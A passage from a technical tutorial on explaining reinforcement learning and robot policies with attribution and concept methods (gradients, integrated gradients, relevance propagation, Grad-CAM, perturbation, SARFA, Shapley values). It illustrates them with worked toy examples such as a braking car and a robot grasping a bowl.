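# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies by Attribution and Concepts

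## Policies, attributions and concepts: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network. It may have billions of parameters, and inspecting them does not show why a particular observation leads to a particular action.

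Two families of methods are meant to fill that gap. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to an action. Concept-based methods test whether the network represents and acts on properties that a person can name and check, such as "object grasped". Many of these methods come from research on classifiers, networks that assign an image or a text to a category. Policies differ from classifiers in ways that matter for explaining them.

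### A robot arm and a bowl

Suppose a robot arm must grasp a black bowl on a table. The running example in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) is a version of this task in which the arm must then put the bowl on a plate.

At every time step the policy receives a state, which here consists of a camera image, the joint angles and the gripper opening. Each number in the state, such as a pixel value or a joint angle, is a state feature. (The literature calls the input an "observation" when it gives only a partial view, as a camera does. Explanation methods score whatever the network receives, so the difference rarely matters here.) The policy returns an action, the arm moves, and a new state arrives. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. If the gripper ends up empty, it is a failure trajectory.

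The simplest reward for this task is 1 at the moment the gripper holds the bowl and 0 at every other step. Rewards in industry have more terms. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for factory air compressors with the reward $R = -(C_{\text{energy}} + P_{\text{pressure}} + P_{\text{switching}})$. This is the negative sum of the electricity cost, a penalty for pressure above a reference level, and a penalty for switching machines on and off too often.

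An agent that cared only about the next reward would never reach for a bowl that is fifty steps away. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

If the reward of 1 arrives as $R_{50}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 0.61 from the start and about 0.91 from step 40. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. If the arm succeeds from its position at step 40 in seven out of ten attempts, and each success takes the same time, the value of that position is about 0.64. A second version, $q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy.

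Actions can be discrete or continuous. In a video game, the policy picks from a short list of joystick moves, and the network outputs a probability for each. A robot arm needs a real number for every motor, many times a second. Engineers can make these numbers discrete by dividing each range into bins. *Physical AI* (2026) describes both approaches in current robot models. The network either predicts actions as tokens, the way a language model predicts words, or has a separate output module that produces the continuous commands directly.

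### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Trial and error on a physical machine is slow and sometimes dangerous, which is why Bezold and colleagues worked with a simulated compressor system. Much of robotics takes another route, imitation learning. People show the robot how to do the task, the system records pairs of states and actions, and training fits the network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, write the objective as

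$$\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,H} \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \ell(s, a; \pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations $\xi$, $H$ their length, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $\ell$ the penalty for deviating from the demonstrated action. No reward appears in it. The robot's users care about whether it grasps the bowl, but training only asks for resemblance to the demonstrator.

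This matters because most recent robot studies concern vision-language-action models. These are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction ("pick up the black bowl"), often with the robot's joint readings, and output robot actions. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text and extend it to actions. *NF-VLA* (2026) gives three standard examples. RT-2 outputs robot actions as text tokens, OpenVLA predicts discretised actions, and π0 adds a module that generates continuous commands by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes.

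According to *FORCE* (2026), these models typically train by imitation first, so the quality of the demonstrations limits what the policy can do. This limit is known as the "imitation ceiling", and reinforcement learning can then help the policy exceed it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) treats expert demonstrations and interaction with the environment as two ways of adapting the same pretrained model.

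A fair part of the evidence about "reinforcement learning policies" in robotics is therefore about policies trained by imitation. The scoring methods mostly carry over, since they need a function from states to actions, however it was trained. The interpretation carries over less well. A reinforcement learning policy is trained on a reward, often alongside a learned value function that can also be explained. Plain imitation never trains an estimate of expected reward, so it makes little sense to ask which input raised that estimate.

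### Attribution needs a target and a baseline

An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to some number, called the target. Different targets give different explanations of the same moment. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three targets: the agent's behaviour (how likely it is to take this action), the outcome (the return it goes on to collect) and its prediction of that outcome. For example, an obstacle behind the bowl might lower the predicted return without changing the command to close the gripper. Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier work often did not make clear which target a score referred to.

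When actions are discrete, the natural target for attribution is the probability of the chosen action. A continuous action consists of several numbers, which researchers have combined in different ways.

- Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, scored the inputs separately for each motor torque and added up the results, weighting each joint by how far the hand moves when only that joint's motor pushes. Their policies came from guided policy search, which optimises individual trajectories and then fits a network to them.
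- *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a wheeled robot whose policy came from reinforcement learning in simulation. It merges the scores for two action dimensions into one map.
- Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, add up the squares of the action module's outputs over all its refinement passes. This target measures how large the outputs are. It does not distinguish a push to the left from an equally strong push to the right.

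An attribution score also needs a baseline, the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for a feature being absent. If the bowl's pixels contributed to the action, the action would have been different without them, but a camera image cannot lack pixels, so other values have to replace them. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tried four baselines for camera images: the average image of the task suite, uniform grey, a blurred copy and random noise. They scored whole input channels (two cameras, joint readings and the instruction) in each phase of a task by their Shapley values, which average a feature's marginal contribution over all orders of revealing the features. The rankings under different baselines correlated at between 0.73 and 0.82, so the top-ranked channels were fairly consistent, but the rankings were not identical. Kim and Park advise trusting the ranking more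 than the sizes of the scores.

### Two kinds of heatmap

A heatmap is a drawing of attribution scores. The familiar kind, also called a saliency map, lies over an image. Agrawal and colleagues produced some for Evo-1, a vision-language-action model, as it carried out the instruction "Rotate the faucet clockwise" in simulation. (They do not describe how its developers trained it.) The method gives a 16 × 16 grid of scores per camera view, which they stretch to the size of the picture and overlay as colour. In words, the sequence looks like this:

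| Time step | Brightest regions of the camera image | Instruction word with high relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak, close to the faucet | "faucet" |
| 15 | Strong, on the gripper and the faucet handle | "clockwise" |
| 30 | Still on the gripper and handle, now in contact | "clockwise" |
| 45 | Fading towards the arm as the turn ends | "clockwise" |

Some corners of the image also light up, although nothing relevant to the task is there.

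The other kind of heatmap is a grid of state features (rows) by time steps (columns), with no image underneath. For the bowl task, with "close the gripper" as the target, it could look like the example below, which uses invented numbers. Positive scores mark features that push the policy towards closing the gripper rather than leaving it open, and negative scores mark the reverse.

| State feature | Step 10 (approach) | Step 30 (above bowl) | Step 40 (closing) | Step 50 (lifting) |
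|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to bowl | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Height above table | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gripper opening | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Wrist angle | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Each column explains one action, and each row follows one feature through the attempt. For example, distance to the bowl keeps the gripper open at step 10 and helps to close it at step 40. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) plots real scores of this kind over an episode in which an arm trained by reinforcement learning moves a lever. The lever's current and desired angles rank as most important, as one would hope, while the arm's own joint angles contribute surprisingly little.

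### Concepts

Pixels are awkward for explaining a policy because a person watching the arm thinks in terms like "the gripper is near the bowl", and no single input corresponds to that. A concept is a property of this kind that a person can name and check. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish state concepts, such as the bowl being grasped, from decision concepts, such as the gripper closing next. A decision concept describes a future action, so it cannot be read from the current camera image, only from the network's internal activity or, afterwards, from the recording.

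Researchers look for concepts as patterns inside the network. One such pattern is a concept activation vector, a direction in one layer that separates examples of the concept from other examples. Finding a pattern supports only the claim that some internal quantity is high when, for example, the bowl is in the gripper. The quantity may have no effect on the action. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add a second test for decision concepts. They clamp the quantity, holding it at a fixed value while the robot runs, and check whether the movement changes in the way the concept's name implies.

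### Four questions about one action

Suppose the gripper closes at step 40, a few centimetres short of the bowl. The question "Why did it do that?" can mean at least four things.

1. Which inputs changed the action? Perhaps a reflection on the table did.
2. Which concepts did the network use? It may have represented "closing next" without ever representing "near the bowl".
3. Which time step decided the outcome? The closing at step 40 may have been hopeless already because of a bad turn at step 25.
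4. Which training data produced the behaviour? Some demonstrators may have closed the gripper early and got away with it.

Which inputs influenced a policy's action and which concepts the policy represents are separate questions, even when they concern the same moment. When a robot fails to grasp a bowl, a heatmap that highlights the bowl is consistent with a policy that misjudged the bowl's position and with one that located the bowl correctly but closed the gripper too soon.

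When a run fails, people want to know at which time steps it went wrong. This question has received much less attention than feature attribution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 54 that score the features behind a single action and 13 that explain a whole sequence. One of the 13 introduced EDGE, a model that predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered most for that reward, for example in a lost game of Pong.

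Tracing behaviour to training data is a separate problem, and its methods usually work with whole trajectories. As *TREX* (2026) points out, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences rather than one data point. One can retrain the policy without certain trajectories and see what changes. Agia and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating mathematically how the expected return would shift if one demonstration counted for slightly more. With less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen this way, they trained policies that matched the state of the art on a simulated benchmark. These estimates help in choosing training data, but they don't show which pixels caused a robot to move its gripper at a given step.

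### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

Unlike an image classifier's output, a robot policy's action affects its later inputs. What the policy does at step 40 changes what the camera sees at step 41, so blanking out an input affects both the immediate action and everything that follows. To capture both effects, Kim and Park re-ran the policy OpenVLA-OFT in simulation from the start for every combination of inputs they tested. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input channel changed from one phase to the next, which a single importance score per channel would have hidden. For pairs in which a later input partly duplicated an earlier one, replacing the earlier input made the gripper drift from its original path by an average of 2.4 centimetres at first and 10.5 centimetres later. The later input often still enabled the policy to complete the task, without bringing the arm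 back to that path.

Consecutive states are also strongly correlated. The arm at step 41 is almost where it was at step 40, so a hundred frames from one attempt provide much less evidence than a hundred independent frames. An internal quantity that seems to track "near the bowl" may instead track something specific to one recording. Ahmed and colleagues therefore accept a name for a quantity only if it holds across a minimum number of fresh attempts and no single attempt supplies too much of the evidence. Features within one state also depend on each other. For example, joint angles largely determine the position of the hand. The lever study warns that its scores assume independent features, which most robots probably don't have.

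Another difficulty is that a policy may have no single right action. A robot arm can grasp a bowl by its left or right rim, whereas a photograph of the bowl has a correct label. Agrawal and colleagues note that the distribution of robot actions often has several peaks for this reason, and models like Evo-1 reach one of them from a random starting point. The policy may therefore produce different actions when run twice on the same image. When they compared actions with and without parts of the image, they had to fix the random numbers first, because otherwise the differences might have been due to chance. A user may also want to know why the arm chose the left rim instead of the right, a contrastive question that ordinary attribution scores are not designed to answer.

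Finally, the return depends on many steps. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution can reveal what influenced the choice of one action without explaining how that action serves the agent's long-term objective. For the bowl, the scores at step 40 might accurately show that distance triggered the closing. Whether closing there was a good idea depends on the next ten steps, which are not in the heatmap's input.

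## Scoring inputs by gradients, relevance and perturbation

Most of the rules for computing attribution scores date from the 2010s, and researchers still use them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) applies four of them to agents trained on Atari games and on a simulated, muscle-driven human body.

Some rules compute gradients of the output, some divide the output into shares and pass them back through the layers, and some alter the input and record how the output changes. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the target, $x_i$ is one state feature and $x'$ is the baseline.

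### Gradients, and a car that brakes

The oldest and cheapest score is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the target rises when feature $i$ rises by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes weight updates during training, gives this number for every feature at once.

Take a car whose policy sets the brake to

$$a = \min(1, 2c) + 0.1v,$$

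where $c$ is the closeness of an obstacle (0 for far away, 1 for almost touching) and $v$ is the car's speed. With $c = 1$ and $v = 1$ the brake command is 1.1. The gradient is $(0, 0.1)$. Taken as an explanation, it puts the braking down to speed and gives the obstacle no part in it.

The reason is saturation. The term $2c$ reaches its cap at $c = 0.5$, so beyond that point a small change in closeness has no effect. The gradient correctly indicates whether the car would brake differently if the obstacle were a centimetre further away, but it is a poor explanation of why the car is braking. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes the same point with the one-input network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, even though its gradient at 2 is zero.

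Policies have many flat regions like this. Motor commands are clipped because motors have limits. Action probabilities also flatten, because once a policy gives an action a probability of 0.99, even a fairly important input barely changes it. Raw gradients of the probability are therefore least informative for confident decisions.

The gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image classifier consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output itself. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. This makes the map steadier, but it fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. In the car example, some copies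 would need a closeness below 0.5.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own answer to saturation was to collect the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the car, let the baseline be $(0, 0)$, meaning no obstacle and no speed. The path raises $c$ and $v$ together from 0 to 1. The slope in $c$ is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its integral is 1. The slope in $v$ is 0.1 throughout, so integrated gradients give $(1, 0.1)$.

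These scores add up to 1.1, exactly the difference between the brake command at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is smooth enough to integrate. It can also be used to check the calculation, because computers approximate the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With only five steps (at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4 and so on), closeness would score 0.8 instead of 1, and the total would be 0.9 instead of 1.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

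Attributions can satisfy completeness whether or not the baseline is sensible. If the baseline has a closeness of 0.6, the cap already applies at the baseline, and closeness gets a score of 0. If the baseline has a closeness of 0.25, the score is 0.5. All three scores are correct, each for a different baseline.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline because a black image contains no objects. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it, so the black bowl from the previous section could be missing from the map of a policy that depends on it. A zero baseline causes a similar problem for joint angles, since zero degrees is a real pose. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a straight line from a zero baseline may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training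 data, where training has not constrained the network's gradients.

The scores also depend on the path. Suppose the car has two sensors with readings $c_1$ and $c_2$, both equal to 1, and brakes with $\min(1, 2c_1 + 2c_2)$. The straight line from zero gives each sensor a score of 0.5. A path that raises $c_1$ first and then $c_2$ gives $c_1$ a score of 1 and $c_2$ a score of 0, because the brake reaches its cap before $c_2$ starts to rise. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every such path preserves completeness and the method's other guarantees, except possibly symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores.

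Sundararajan and colleagues argued from symmetry that the straight line is the natural choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of assumptions. These arguments support the straight line as a fair way to share credit, but they don't establish what a robot would do without one of its sensors.

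### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output instead of the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the output neuron a relevance equal to $f(x)$ and hand this amount down layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. In the simplest version, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the share

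$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{u_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j u_j w_{jk}},$$

where $u_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. A neuron that supplied 60% of the incoming signal gets 60% of the relevance. Each neuron adds up what it receives from above and passes it on, so the total stays the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

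This is the conservation rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares it to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction flows out again. In practice, some relevance is lost to the biases (the constants that a network adds at each neuron) and to the small terms that keep the denominator from becoming zero.

Bach and colleagues were frank that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one. The car shows how much can go wrong. Here are two ways to wire the same policy:

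$$a = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - 2c) + 0.1v \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = 2c - \max(0,\, 2c - 1) + 0.1v.$$

The two networks give the same brake command for every $c$ and $v$. In the left-hand network, at $c = v = 1$, the bracket is negative, so the max term is 0 and the only input signal reaching the output is 0.1 from speed. The formula above leaves out the constant 1, which is a bias, so speed gets all 1.1 of the relevance and closeness gets 0. At the same inputs, the output of the right-hand network receives 2 and −1 from closeness and 0.1 from speed, so closeness gets 1 and speed gets 0.1. Both maps conserve relevance, but the first attributes the braking entirely to speed and the second attributes it mostly to closeness.

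Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the method for this reason, using a different pair of networks. Sarpong and Commey, however, rate it as independent of the wiring under its standard rules. Part of the disagreement is about biases. If each bias keeps its own share, both wirings of the car give closeness 0 and speed 0.1, and the remaining 1 goes to the biases. The wiring no longer matters, but the explanation again leaves out the obstacle. This version amounts to multiplying each gradient by its input value, so, like the gradient, it misses inputs whose effect has saturated.

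Researchers usually combine several rules for propagating relevance. For Atari-playing networks, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used a rule in the upper layers that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the bottom layers, it split relevance by squared weights, or equally among all inputs regardless of weight. Equal splitting probably makes the maps smoother, but it also means that their finest detail doesn't come from the policy, so readers need to know which rules produced a map.

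### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM exploits the structure of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the target over each feature map, and use the averages as weights:

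$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so the method takes very little compute. The map is coarse, though. In the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide, and the tip of a gripper might fill one cell.

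The max in the formula discards negative contributions. This makes sense for a classifier, because regions that count against "cat" often show another object, such as a dog. For a motor command, however, a negative contribution pushes the command in the other direction. Suppose the car's camera network outputs the brake command and Grad-CAM highlights the obstacle. If the network is rewritten to output acceleration, the negative of the brake command, every weight $\alpha_k$ changes sign and the obstacle drops out of the map, although the car behaves exactly as before. Grad-CAM users should therefore draw maps for both $f$ and $-f$ when the command is signed.

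Averaging over positions can also mislead. If a filter's response raises the command on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, the filter's weight is zero and neither region appears in the heatmap. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

Many vision-language-action models use transformers, the network type behind language models, and may lack the convolutional layers that some attribution methods need. Transformers compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input feeds into each other part and can be plotted as a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey summarise the argument that these weights alone do not establish what the output depended on, because quite different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

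### Perturbation

Perturbation methods skip the network's insides. They replace a feature with its baseline value and measure the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

Removing the obstacle from the car's input lowers the brake command from 1.1 to 0.1, and setting the speed to zero lowers it to 1. These decreases give scores of $(1, 0.1)$, the same as for integrated gradients. Perturbation can detect an effect that the slope misses because it changes the input enough to leave the flat region.

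The two methods match here partly by luck, because the car's formula adds one term for closeness and one for speed, and the methods always agree on such sums. They disagree on the two redundant sensors. Removing either sensor leaves the brake at its cap, so each scores 0, although the car would not brake at all if both were removed. The same error can easily occur with robots that have two cameras, or joint readings that duplicate what the camera shows.

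On images, a grey square is the simplest replacement, but it adds edges that were not there before. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, chose a local blur. With $I_t$ as the current frame, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = M_{ij} \odot B_t + (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t,$$

where $B_t$ is a copy of the whole frame under a Gaussian blur of width 3, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M_{ij}$ is a soft round mask centred on the pixel $(i, j)$. Near the centre the blurred copy replaces the original, and further out the original remains. In the game Pong this smears the ball and makes its position uncertain without deleting it.

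The score for that location is half the squared change in the policy's output:

$$S_\pi(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The logits $\pi_u$ are the raw numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The input $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. Greydanus and colleagues computed one score per 5-pixel patch of an 80 × 80 frame and stretched the result to full size. They trained their main agents with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) together.

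One of these agents beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, usually with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to its opponent. They may be right, but the ball could also score low for an agent that depends on it completely. The network has a memory of earlier frames, which the method does not blur, so an agent that had followed the ball for half a second could probably still place it when one frame was blurred.

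Blurring does not change an evenly coloured surface, so a large blank wall scores close to zero even if the policy relies on it to steer. Blurring also produces frames that did not occur in training, so a large change in output may be due to the unfamiliar frame rather than the importance of the blurred region.

Scores from different moments are also hard to compare. In a side experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They cautioned that this might be when the policy is most sensitive to disturbances of any kind. Likewise, a bright frame elsewhere in the video could mark a close decision rather than an important object.

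### How the target changes the map

The squared change in all the logits treats every action alike, so it measures how much a patch matters to the policy's output as a whole rather than to the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods highlighted it because removing it makes White's position much worse. They also highlighted a black pawn whose removal would have made a different bishop move more attractive. The version of Stockfish used in the paper evaluates positions with hand-written rules and searches ahead, so it is not a trained policy, but the paper's method needs only a score for each move.

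The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Three moves have Q-values (expected returns) of 2, 1 and 0, the agent plays the best one, and a softmax converts the values into probabilities. Each row shows the result of removing one piece.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | Half squared change in the value estimate | Half squared change in the probabilities |
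|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, not involved | −1, −2, −3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Knight, supports the chosen move | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Pawn, holds back the second move | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

Each of the last three columns would produce a different heatmap. The queen scores highest in two of them and zero in the third. The pawn has no effect on the chosen move's Q-value but has the largest effect on the probabilities. Treating the raw Q-values as logits and squaring their changes would give the queen a score of 13.5 and each of the others a score of 2, even though removing the queen leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because the maps looked sharper, but such a map can highlight places where a perturbation would not change the agent's behaviour.

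The actor's map and the critic's map also differ in real agents, as Greydanus and colleagues found when they drew both. In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked the alien that the agent was about to aim at, while the critic's map still marked one that the agent had just shot. In Breakout, where a good player digs a tunnel through the brick wall, the critic's map highlighted fairly little at first. Twenty frames later, it settled on the far left of the wall and stayed there for the next 70 frames. This supports the conclusion that the agent's estimate of its future score depended on those bricks, though a viewer who saw only the critic's map might think that the agent was using them to choose its moves.

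When a policy outputs a continuous command, the sign of each input's score matters. Suppose a parked car on the left shifts a robot's steering command by +0.3, towards the right, and a cyclist on the right shifts it by −0.3, so the robot drives straight on. A signed map of the command shows the two objects in opposite colours, so a reader can see that their effects cancel. A squared map shows them as equally bright spots, just as it would if both had shifted the command to the right. Squaring also distorts proportions. For the braking car, scores of 1 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.005, which changes their ratio from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1.

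### SARFA: one action and nothing else

Puri and colleagues wanted a score that would ignore both the queen and the pawn. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. The first is the fall in the chosen action's softmax probability when a feature disappears:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a), \qquad P(s, \hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}}.$$

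Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the altered one. This property, called specificity, handles the queen example because lowering all Q-values equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The other quantity, relevance, concerns the remaining actions. The method sets the chosen action aside, computes a softmax over the rest before and after the removal, and measures how far the two distributions lie apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero for identical distributions. It then sets $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, so that $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as it changes. The final score is the harmonic mean

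$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p},$$

which is low whenever either part is low.

In the table's example, the queen scores 0, as intended. The knight, with $\Delta p = 0.45$ and $K = 1$, scores 0.62. The pawn, with $\Delta p = 0.41$ and $K = 0.85$, still scores 0.55, only slightly less than the knight. The map did leave the pawn out in Puri and colleagues' chess position, but $K$ drops slowly (it takes a divergence of 1 to halve it), so the formula doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

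The scores also depend on the scale of the reward. If every Q-value in the example triples, the agent still picks the same move in each position, but the knight's score rises to 0.95 and the pawn's to 0.93. Anyone comparing SARFA maps between agents with different reward scales should probably rescale the Q-values first.

Puri and colleagues listed further limits of their method. It removes features, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered, although an open line is often the reason for a chess move. Removal can also create impossible states, such as a chess position without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle. Finally, the method tests features one at a time, so the problem of the redundant sensors applies here too.

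### Reconstructing the action from its parts

A map for one action doesn't tell a user why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approached this by scoring every feature for every available action. They then label each feature $i$ with the action to which it contributes most,

$$G(s)_i = \arg\max_a\; g(s, f_a)_i,$$

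where $g$ is any attribution method and $f_a$ is the network's output for action $a$. In Pac-Man, a food pellet to the west of the player would typically carry the label "go west". The labelled features then vote. Only those within a certain reach $\lambda$ of the player count, and the action with the most votes is the reconstructed action. A second version lets all features vote but gives distant ones less weight.

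Chen and colleagues added the reach limit after noticing that ordinary heatmaps often gave very high scores to pellets far across the maze, even though removing distant features seldom changed the agent's choice. Researchers can choose how to measure reach. Chen and colleagues counted steps in Pac-Man and the bricks in the way in Breakout.

The reconstruction considers all the actions, so we can check the explanation by counting how often the vote agrees with the agent's real choice. However, it doesn't reproduce the probabilities, so a policy that goes west with probability 0.51 can have the same reconstruction as one that goes west with probability 0.99. The vote also ignores the size of the scores, so a pellet that slightly favours west counts as much as one that strongly favours it.

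Chen and colleagues tested the method on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Removing one feature at a time gave the best agreement in most of their games. Integrated gradients did worse, and they suspected the all-zero baseline was the cause, because a state of all zeros means nothing in these games. The agreement figures they highlight are the best over all attribution methods and values of $\lambda$, so they somewhat overstate typical agreement.

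### What a map costs

The methods differ enormously in the number of passes through the network, and in how much access to it they need.

| Method | Passes for one map | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20–300 forward and backward | Gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward with special rules | Every layer |
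| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Last convolutional layer |
| Blurred patches, as in Greydanus and colleagues | 257 forward (256 patches and the original) | Outputs only |
| SARFA on a chess position | At most 31 forward | Outputs only |

Compute matters little when explaining one Atari frame. But explaining an attempt of 50 time steps by blurring patches takes 12,850 forward passes, which is a lot of compute for a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters. Each forward pass does return all motor commands at once, so the same blurred inputs provide maps for every joint. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each command being explained.

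Beylier and colleagues made layer-wise relevance propagation their main method partly because it takes less computation and produces sharper maps. They add up the relevance of all pixels that belong to one object, such as the paddle, average this sum over 50 inputs, and track it during training, rather than reading single heatmaps. They then repeat their key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurred patches.

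Repeating an analysis with other methods is sensible because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path and definition of a missing feature, and that it otherwise reflects the choices that went into the methods.

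Agreement between attribution methods also needs scrutiny, because methods that share a weakness can make the same mistake. In the braking car example, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and relevance propagation with biases included all give the obstacle a score of zero, even though the car is braking for it.

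## Shapley values and the problem of a missing feature

Removing one feature at a time gives misleading scores when features duplicate each other, as with the car's two obstacle sensors, which both score 0. Shapley values avoid this by also measuring what a feature adds when other features are missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a game's payoff fairly among the players who earned it together.

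### The formula and its axioms

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(C)$ be the target when the policy knows only the features in the subset $C$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

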